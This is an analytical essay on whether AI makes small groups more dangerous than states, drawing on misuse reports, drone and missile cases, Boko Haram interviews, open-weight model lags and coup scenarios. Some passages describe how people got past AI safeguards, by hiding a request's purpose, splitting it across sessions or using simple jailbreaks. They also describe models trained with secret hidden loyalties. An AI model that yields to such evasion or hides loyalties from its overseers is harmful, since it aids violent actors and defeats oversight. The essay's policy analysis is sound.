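An unlikely outbreak could matter as much as war if it killed enough people. At a 0.7% chance per year, an outbreak that killed 10 million people would mean 70,000 expected deaths a year, a little under half the number who died in state-based conflicts in 2025. For expected deaths to match those from the conflicts, the outbreak would have to kill about 22 million people. If small groups were responsible for only a fifth of that 0.7%, the outbreaks they caused would have to kill about 110 million people on average to match the same toll.

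## Has AI made small groups more dangerous in cyberattack, drone and missile warfare?

AI has made small groups much more capable in cyberattack, where most of the work is reading and writing code. It has helped them less with drones and missiles, which also require hardware, explosives and practice. No small group is known to have used AI to kill thousands of people in any of these three ways.

### Hacking without a team

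A hacking campaign against dozens of organisations used to need a team of people with different skills. Some found weak points and wrote programs to exploit them, while others explored the victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. Governments and a few large criminal gangs could assemble such teams. In its September 2026 report on the misuse of Claude, Anthropic describes several campaigns in which AI agents did most of this work.

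One campaign involved operators in the Chinese city of Changsha, at least two of them undergraduates. They set AI agents to search for unknown software flaws around the clock. One automated search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month. Another found several flaws in a major security product, and the operators confirmed these in their own tests. They targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic calls the campaign espionage, and some of the material they gathered matched the interests of state intelligence, so they may not have been a small group in the strict sense.

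A single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026 fits the definition better. The activist pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The activist stole about 140,000 records from one platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. The month-long campaign used AI access stolen from other customers.

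Criminals have also become faster. People apparently linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters used one stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another of the gang's affiliates broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the company's customers.

Anthropic concludes in its report that criminals and state hackers now differ mainly in what they want, rather than in how sophisticated they are. CyberScoop's summary was that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage. The cases in the report don't quite support that. Russian spies used AI to rebuild their malicious software whenever a security product recognised it, and they compromised hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach particular Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A French-speaking activist broke into a third of the political organisations on a list, but that does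 not show that the activist could have done what the Russian spies did.

AI's share of the improvement is also hard to measure, because nobody has compared the same hackers with and without it. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI agents, rather than for their technical skill. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures cover people whom Anthropic caught trying, and give little indication of how often they succeeded.

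Still, AI probably explains much of how one person could attack 42 organisations. The methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords and equipment whose owners had not installed updates, but AI reduced the resources needed to use them. Anthropic argues that because each attack now takes fewer resources and the possible gain is about the same, targets that were once not worth the trouble now are. So far, AI has increased the number of attempts more than the damage done by each successful attack. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in the report.

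### One researcher and a 270-digit number

A successful codebreaking effort in September 2026 saved labour in the same way, and its conditions are better documented. RSA, a widely used encryption method, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Researchers test its strength by trying to factor published challenge numbers.

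In 2020 a team of six factored an 829-bit number, which has 250 digits. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the calculation took tens of thousands of machines a few months, equivalent to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Accounts differ on whether AI helped him, and Scientific American reported that it seemingly did not.

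Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring the 896-bit number with Claude and gives the two primes. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips used for AI. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. It ran on up to 2,048 of Anthropic's GPUs when they were not needed for more urgent work, according to technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* ("How Claude Factored RSA-896 on 2,048 GPUs").

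Claude did the programming that would otherwise have taken specialists, but it did not find a faster mathematical method. Anthropic's data centres supplied the computing power, which someone without a data centre could rent. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, 30 GPU-years would cost about $530,000, which a successful criminal gang could afford.

The standard formula for the method's running time gives a rough idea of what larger numbers would require:

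| Size of the number | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 years | about $530,000 |
| 1,024 bits | about 30 times | about 900 years | about $16 million |
| 2,048 bits | about 35 billion times | about a trillion years | far more than the world's output |

AI reduced the number of experts needed from six to one, but it did not make modern encryption breakable. Most current RSA systems use keys of 2,048 bits or more, which ordinary computers still cannot break (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Some old equipment may still rely on 1,024-bit keys, which Weis considers vulnerable to anyone with a large set of GPUs.

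### Could a cyberattack kill thousands of people?

A cyberattack would most plausibly kill many people by cutting off something they need to stay alive, such as electricity or hospital care. Even states have not killed people this way on a large scale. In December 2015 hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours, and nobody is known to have died.

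Accidents and storms give a better idea of what a longer power failure could do. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses without power, many of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from cold. Attackers who wanted to kill thousands would probably have to cause a wider failure and keep the power off for weeks, despite engineers' efforts to restore it. That would be much easier if they could destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

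Computer code can destroy machinery. The Stuxnet program, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Stuxnet killed no one, and its makers needed detailed knowledge of a particular plant. An accidental gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, so a deliberate disaster on that scale is conceivable, though an attacker would have to defeat safety systems and workers as well as computers.

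The closest thing to a physical attack in Anthropic's cyber cases came from ShinyHunters affiliates, who broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. They wanted money, and an extortion gang has little to gain from a national blackout. AI would help a group that did want a blackout with the hacking, but the group would still need to understand the equipment. A small group could cripple many organisations with a cyberattack today, but a cyberattack that kills on the scale of a nuclear or biological attack remains hypothetical.

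### Cartels learned to use drones before chatbots

Striking a chosen target from several kilometres away, without risking a pilot, used to require an air force or guided missiles. Jenkins predicted in 1975 that small groups would acquire this ability through portable missiles, but they acquired much of it through cheap commercial drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from such drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, years before ChatGPT was released.

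The increase in attacks by Mexican cartels also began before AI could have had much to do with it. The figures come from Kempkey and colleagues:

| Period | Drone attacks by cartels | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | |
| 2021 | 107 | 21 times |
| 2022 | 233 | 2.2 times |
| First half of 2023 | 260 | 2.2 times, if the second half was similar |

The steepest rise came in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November, so neither can explain it. If people linked to cartels did later train with Ukraine's foreign legion, the training may have made subsequent attacks more effective. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread from war zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not.

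Jihadists in Nigeria also learned from fighters elsewhere. Members of Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which broke away from the Nigerian group Boko Haram, asked jihadists in Syria for information about drones, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. ISWAP later sent four drones carrying grenades to attack a military base in Borno, in north-eastern Nigeria. *Digital Shadows* describes this as the group's first attempt to attack directly with drones, which it had previously used to watch its enemies.

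AI could allow a drone to choose and pursue a target without a pilot, a capability that a war-zone instructor cannot provide. In May 2026 a small team of Russian freelancers began using Claude to write software for a swarm of such drones, designed to pick out targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic found that the team had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but does not report that the finished swarm ever flew. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim to have money from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies. If the claim was false, this is the clearest case in the report of a small group trying to build a weapon that only advanced armed forces could have developed a few years ago.

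Even a working swarm would not necessarily be a catastrophic weapon. If each successful strike killed two people, a group would need about 1,500 of them to kill as many people as al-Qaeda did on 11 September 2001. Buying, arming and hiding that many drones would take a large organisation. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at their bases, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken more than eighteen months to prepare.

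### Rocket engineers in northern Yemen

Anthropic's report also describes a group of engineers in northern Yemen who were working on three guided weapons projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version, designed to glide at more than five times the speed of sound.

Designing the software that steers such a weapon normally takes a team of specialised engineers. The Yemeni group instead used several copies of Claude, one to write code, one to do research and one to review the code. The group hid what the software was for and split its requests across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through.

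The engineers test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why it had failed, so the test was apparently unsuccessful. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a usable weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation software they could run without Claude.

AI helped substantially in this case, but only with software. Anthropic notes that the people involved, like those in its other cases of weapons design, already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. A group without rocket motors, a workshop or a place to test would have got much less from the same help. The failed test also shows that software can work in a simulation and still fall far short of producing a missile that hits its target.

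Anthropic does not name the engineers' employer. The Houthis, an armed movement that has held Yemen's capital since 2014, control most of the north of the country, where they collect taxes and run ministries. They receive weapons from Iran and have fired ballistic missiles at Israel since 2023. If the engineers worked for them, the case does not involve a small group in the strict sense, however few people took part, because a movement that governs millions of people has many of the resources of a state. The planned range would not have been new to the Houthis either. AI might have helped them depend less on Iran. That would matter to their neighbours, but it would not show that a few people can now build ballistic missiles on their own.

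### What Boko Haram did with chatbots

The most detailed evidence of how an active terrorist organisation uses AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both major factions, ISWAP and its rival JAS. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

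Both factions had used AI to plan attacks, repair and improve weapons, avoid detection and review operations afterwards. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports that they used ChatGPT, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and got round some of the safeguards. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that factions had AI teams of five to twenty people, whose answers were used in daily operations. Former commanders said AI helped them coordinate attacks with smaller units and make bombs less likely to kill their own side. Some said it had helped them build better attack drones.

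Much of this was ordinary. In one case, a trench around a military base stopped fighters on motorcycles, who regrouped and asked AI for help before attacking again, according to a New York Times account excerpted on skybrian-links. Another fighter explained the appeal in an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

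Juelich told the news agency AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Foreign trainers from Islamic State had taught the Nigerians to use the tools. Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached Islamic State's other branches, because the organisation shares technical knowledge among them. The effects of war-zone learning and AI are hard to separate here, because an international network of fighters spread the use of chatbots.

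The interviews are good evidence that the factions used AI, but much weaker evidence that it made them deadlier. Former members can report what they asked and whether they found the answers useful, but not how an attack would have gone without them. They may also exaggerate, or repeat what colleagues told them. Worldwide deaths from terrorism fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, so any increase caused by AI was smaller than the decrease from other causes. But ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved in 2024, so they were describing models much weaker than those available now.

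Newer models can still be persuaded to help. Juelich cites a test by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of the US Congress, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. The plans included mass-casualty bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. The test shows that safeguards fail, but nobody tried to carry out the plans, so it doesn't show how much they would have helped.

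Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional, although HSToday reports that some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons. Like the Houthis, its factions are large armed organisations. A cell of five cannot assign twenty people to question chatbots full-time, but it also needs less coordination, and each of its members can use the same chatbots.

### Do terrorists pioneer new weapons?

Many specialists expected terrorists to adopt AI slowly, which fits the preference for accessible, proven tools that Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin describe. Subrahmanian expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, but not to transform terrorism suddenly. He says it will also strengthen counterterrorism tools.

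Juelich's findings count more against the expectation that terrorists would adopt AI slowly than against the claim that they prefer proven tools. Boko Haram's members used chatbots that were already popular with the public, and asked them about bombs, motorcycles and drones they already had. They were quick to adopt a proven tool and did not invent a new kind of weapon. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar who introduced Juelich's article, wrote that such groups are "eagerly turning" to AI for far more than propaganda. That eagerness is compatible with the older view of their preferences if AI has become accessible and reliable enough to meet their usual standard.

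Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, describes a similar delay with social media. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues wondered in 2007 why al-Qaeda was making so little use of it, but three years later the group was using it in earnest. In his experience, terrorists adopt technology later than American students but earlier than large government bureaucracies.

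Fishman thinks discussion of AI and terrorism focuses too much on mass killing. Terrorists have always relied on limited violence with large political effects, and he expects AI to help them mainly by letting them strike particular people or places from a distance. Until now they have often had to send someone close to the target, sometimes to die there, but a drone that finds its own target removes that need.

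He gives three reasons why governments hesitate to use fully autonomous weapons: they may hit the wrong target, an expensive system may fail, and killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. All three matter less to terrorists, because they often attack unprotected civilians and use cheap weapons. A system too unreliable for the front line in Ukraine could still be disastrous in a city street. Terrorists can therefore make do with open-weight models, which are less capable than the best models but can run on the weapon itself, beyond any company's control.

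This argument fits the record better than predictions of mass killing do, and it supports a different conclusion from the one the Bush administration drew in 2002. The danger Fishman describes is closer to the disruption that Jenkins foresaw in 1975. Fishman compares AI's possible effect to that of the AK-47 rifle, which changed the world without allowing any single user to destroy a city. He says that governments and companies should prepare both for this kind of disruption and for mass killing, including biological attacks.

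Fishman expects terrorists to carry out attacks with autonomous or partly autonomous weapons within the next few years. He wrote most of the article in late 2024, and acknowledges that his company sells safety services to AI developers, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. The Russian freelancers' project gives some support to his forecast, since a small team got as far as testing the software on real hardware. Terrorists could also wait for armies to perfect such drones in Ukraine and then copy them, without inventing anything themselves.

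## Does AI strengthen states more than it strengthens small groups?

AI can make a small group more capable but still leave it weaker relative to the government trying to stop it, because police, armies and intelligence services use AI too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot has a 10% chance of succeeding if undiscovered, and that the police miss half of such plots. The chance of a successful attack is 5%. If AI triples the group's chance to 30% but the police now miss only one plot in ten, the chance of a successful attack falls to 3%. If the police still miss four plots in ten, the chance rises to 12%.

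Relative strength matters most when one side has to defeat the other. A militia that wants to hold a city must beat the army that comes to retake it, so it is worse off if the army gains more from AI. A group that only wants to kill people doesn't have to beat an army. If AI enabled five people to start an epidemic, AI-improved fighter aircraft wouldn't help the victims, though better vaccines and disease surveillance might.

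Governments and large companies hold most of what makes AI powerful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. Computing power matters even when everybody has the same model, because the owner of a data centre can run thousands of copies at once. AI companies can also use their strongest models before anyone else. States also have secret data, factories that can turn a design into thousands of weapons, and intelligence services that can intercept a group's messages.

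Small groups can ignore the laws, safety tests and purchasing rules that slow down a government department. They also choose the time and place of an attack, so they can look for a weakly guarded target, while the government has to protect every possible target.

### How a capability spreads

A new ability usually appears first in a model that only a very rich company could afford to train. For a while only the company's staff can use it. The company then sells access over the internet, where it can block dangerous requests and ban customers. Meanwhile, researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Soon another developer publishes an open-weight model that performs as well, and anyone can download it and run it outside the developer's control. Finally, a model small enough for a home computer catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that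 this last step happens within a year of the ability's first appearance.

AI hacking ability gets cheaper quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that came out five months later and did about as well on short hacking tasks. The tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 each with DeepSeek.

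Falling costs do not by themselves allow followers to overtake leaders in AI. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of getting more out of each unit of computing power. The access effect is that more people can afford a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, gets a better model for the same money. The largest investor therefore reaches each new capability first, and has more advanced ones by the time smaller investors reach it.

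Suppose that efficiency doubles every year, each actor's spending stays the same, and a dangerous capability requires 1,000 units of effective computing power (spending multiplied by efficiency).

| Year | Leading company | Smaller company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 125 | 1 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 128,000 | 1,024 |

The smaller company gets the capability after three years and the small group after ten. By then the group is about a thousand times as capable as when it started, but the leader still has a thousand times as much computing power as the group.

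The ten-year wait in this example assumes that the group trains its own model. If it downloads an existing one instead, the wait falls to months. Small groups therefore depend on companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon, which spend heavily on models and then publish the weights. If these companies stopped publishing weights, new capabilities would take much longer to reach people without a data centre.

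### Three months or seven?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag as the time since a closed model first scored as high on a single index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

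Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and estimated a lag of six to seven months. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, using an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

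Part of the difference between these estimates comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those whose questions are private. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably better show how it would handle an unfamiliar task. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculates the average lag in general ability for the first months of 2026.

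| Source | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

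In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The later estimates are near the bottom of that range or slightly below it.

Open models are a few months behind closed ones in biology too, according to SaferAI, a non-profit that tested GLM-5.2 (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). The model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

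These lags are only a rough guide to how long small groups have to wait. The true interval may be longer, because companies may have had private models with the same abilities well before they released one. But some people get dangerous help from closed models immediately by stealing access or evading the safeguards, as the activist who attacked European political parties and the members of Boko Haram did. The company can still watch what people ask a closed model, ban them or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this after an open-weight release.

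### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, defines an "adaptation buffer" as the time between a clear forecast that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and the point when that ability becomes widely available. Governments and companies can use this time to build defences.

Her argument depends on the difference between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models need more and more money and chips, so only a few companies can build them, and governments can watch those companies. But an AI that could help a novice attack a power grid would be just as dangerous when it was two years out of date, and by then many more people could afford to run it.

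*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that restrictions also impede beneficial uses. It too recommended adapting society to the technology.

According to Toner, companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous abilities, and researchers can do so by forecasting such abilities earlier, for example by running uplift trials. The Federation of American Scientists recommends restricting abilities that favour attackers and strengthening the use of AI in defence.

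In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated hacking tools from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that April, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

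The head start lasted about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Zhipu's open-weight model could also build complete hacking tools, and that simple techniques overcame its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. By June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from hostile users.

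Five months is enough for a software company to fix hundreds of bugs, but a hospital may need years to replace its old equipment. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. There would be no buffer if someone discovered a technique that made models already on people's computers much better at hacking.

### Spending more on both sides

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that whether a new technology favours attackers or defenders can depend on how much both sides invest. In many cases, they argue, extra investment by both sides helps attackers while the amounts are small and helps defenders once they are large.

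One of their examples is an invasion. If both countries have tiny armies, the defender can't cover the whole border. If both armies grow somewhat, the attacker has enough troops to exploit the gaps. Once both armies are very large, the defender has enough soldiers to leave no gaps.

Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose that a program has V flaws and that attackers and defenders each have a chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The number that attackers know about and defenders don't is, on average:

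V × p × (1 − p)

Attackers do best when p is well between zero and one, because they find almost nothing when it is close to zero, and defenders find almost every flaw that attackers find when it is close to one. The table uses a program with 100 flaws and adds a case in which one fix in five never reaches users' computers.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws attackers can use if everyone installs every fix | Flaws attackers can use if one fix in five is missing |
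|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

AI makes both attackers and defenders more likely to find flaws in software. If everyone installs the fixes, software should become more dangerous for a while and then much safer. If they don't, attackers keep most of what they gained from AI, even when a company finds every flaw in its product.

The example leaves out the new flaws that programmers introduce as they write new code. On the other hand, attackers and defenders who use similar models will often find the same flaws, which leaves attackers with fewer that defenders have missed. Defenders do better with a stronger model. If they found 90% of the flaws in the example and attackers with an older model found 50%, only five would remain for attackers to use, provided everyone installed the fixes.

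Installing fixes is the slow part, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but had not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, which a small criminal gang can easily afford. Mozilla could shorten this gap by sending out its updates faster, but nobody controls how quickly thousands of factories and hospitals update their own machines.

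By the autumn of 2026, the number of known software flaws was rising very fast. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures called "Black October". Lambert expects the number to take a long time to level off, and sees the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working. Software may be in the middle of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where attackers do best, but the rising count isn't enough to show this, because defenders found many of the flaws.

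Defence against pandemics is slower still. Scientists published the genome of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed a vaccine within days, but mass vaccination in Western countries began only in December. AI could shorten the design stage, but trials, manufacturing and approval took up most of those eleven months.

Delay is costly because infections multiply. If cases double every week, a response that starts four weeks late faces sixteen times as many.

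More spending could still favour the defender in the end. If each patient infects R other people on average, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/R

For an outbreak to die out, precautions must prevent more than half of infections if each infected person would otherwise infect two others, and more than three-quarters if each would infect four. Weaker precautions only slow the outbreak. Good masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, so a country could prepare them before it knew which germ an attacker would choose. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, as well as vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. These measures depend more on factories and buildings than on intelligence, so having better AI than the attackers helps a government less here than in cybersecurity.

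### New dangers from governments

The advantages AI gives states also make them more dangerous to one another and to their own people. Governments already have the laboratories, materials and test sites that small groups lack, so they can make more use of AI's advice on weapons. AI could also help them hide nuclear programmes from inspectors, as Allison and Herzog's model suggests.

Some people expect much larger effects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country or company to build AI far beyond human ability could gain overwhelming power. On this view, AI would speed up AI research, so a small lead would keep growing. The leader could then develop missile defences that made its rivals' nuclear weapons useless, cyberattacks that disabled their ability to retaliate, and enormous swarms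 of drones. If this is right, a government with a three-month lead may become unbeatable, even though three months may not be enough time for society to prepare its defences.

Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without allowing any country to defeat all the others. They also describe people who think no government could control an AI powerful enough to make that possible. The dominance doctrine therefore holds only if AI advances extremely fast and its owners remain in charge of it. But a group with a few downloaded models does not become a serious rival to a great power in any of these accounts.

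Surveillance has always required a large staff. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, for a population of some 16 million. AI can read messages and follow faces on cameras at a tiny fraction of the cost, which would help any government find people who are planning an attack, but would also help a dictatorship find its critics. The surveillance Bostrom proposes as a remedy for small groups with catastrophic weapons thus makes it easier for a government to oppress its citizens, and the better it works, the harder that government may be to remove.

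The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may also leave leaders less time to think before they respond to a warning of attack. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it was a false alarm. A faster system might have given him less time to doubt the warning, or passed it straight to a commander who trusted the machine. The Federation also notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the number of American and Russian nuclear weapons.

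### Beyond the lone virus-maker

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies and their advisers pay too much attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and organised groups. They agree that AI has made a biological attack easier, and retell the story of Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector who took a dozen test tubes to a meeting with officials next to the White House in 2023. The tubes contained ingredients that could have caused a deadly pandemic if assembled correctly, and Casagrande said that a chatbot had given him the recipe.

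Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue that testing an AI model for one weapon reveals little about the risk from others. Making sarin requires different steps from making a virus, so a model could pass a test for one and still be dangerous for the other. Some companies publish their results on pandemics but not on chemical weapons or improvised explosives. AI can also help people evade export controls, which is more useful to a government buying equipment than to someone working alone. Hersman and Nelson want intelligence agencies and AI companies to share what they know through staff with security clearances. The agencies know who is trying to get weapons, and the companies can see what people ask the models.

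The record supports much of their complaint. Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State were organisations, and the larger laboratory trials of AI have mainly tested individual novices. Anthropic's September report, which covered state-supported scientists and Yemeni missile engineers, came seven months after their article and fills part of the gap. Companies have reason to concentrate on pandemics, because a contagious virus could kill far more people than sarin. That justifies concern about the weapon, but a state or a large organisation could make it more easily than a loner could.

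### A coup with fewer accomplices

AI could also help a few people inside a government or an AI company seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed many others to obey them. When hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, fewer people would be able to refuse such orders.

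*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and that loyalty might persist after the armed forces adopted the model. Or a few insiders might keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, run propaganda and hack their opponents. The paper recommends that several institutions share access to the most capable systems, and that outsiders inspect those systems for hidden loyalties.

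An AI-enabled coup could happen only if AI became much more capable and armed forces relied on it heavily. A plotter would need obedient drones or robots as well as advanced software, and ordinary officers would probably still control many weapons. Training a model to have a loyalty that skilled inspectors can't detect may also be difficult. But a coup might succeed if machines replaced only the few units that guard the capital.

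Such a plot would involve very few people, but they would not be a small group in the sense used here, because they would have the resources of a government or a giant company. The danger therefore combines two features that the 2002 strategy treated as opposites, a small number of plotters and the power of a state. Amadori and colleagues add that even a country that won the AI race might not remain stable internally. Better AI helps a government fight terrorists, but it also makes it more important who controls that government.

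### Different remedies for rivals and terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes one policy for rival states and another for terrorists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think fear of sabotage would deter states from trying.

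Terrorists have no large data centre to sabotage, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny them dangerous AI. As Toner summarises the policy, governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse.

The plan treats states and small groups differently because a state that trains a very advanced model needs hundreds of thousands of chips in places that satellites can see, and it has a great deal to lose. But a government might mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and attack it, which could start the war that the plan was meant to prevent.

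Denying AI to terrorists is harder than denying them nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls have been partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first have to watch only enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects controls on a fixed level of AI ability to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

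Measurements from 2026 support her view on hacking. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company's network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so tracking large shipments of chips would not have stopped a group from running one. No government can recall weights people have already downloaded. Protecting unreleased models from theft is still worthwhile, because it preserves the few months defenders have.

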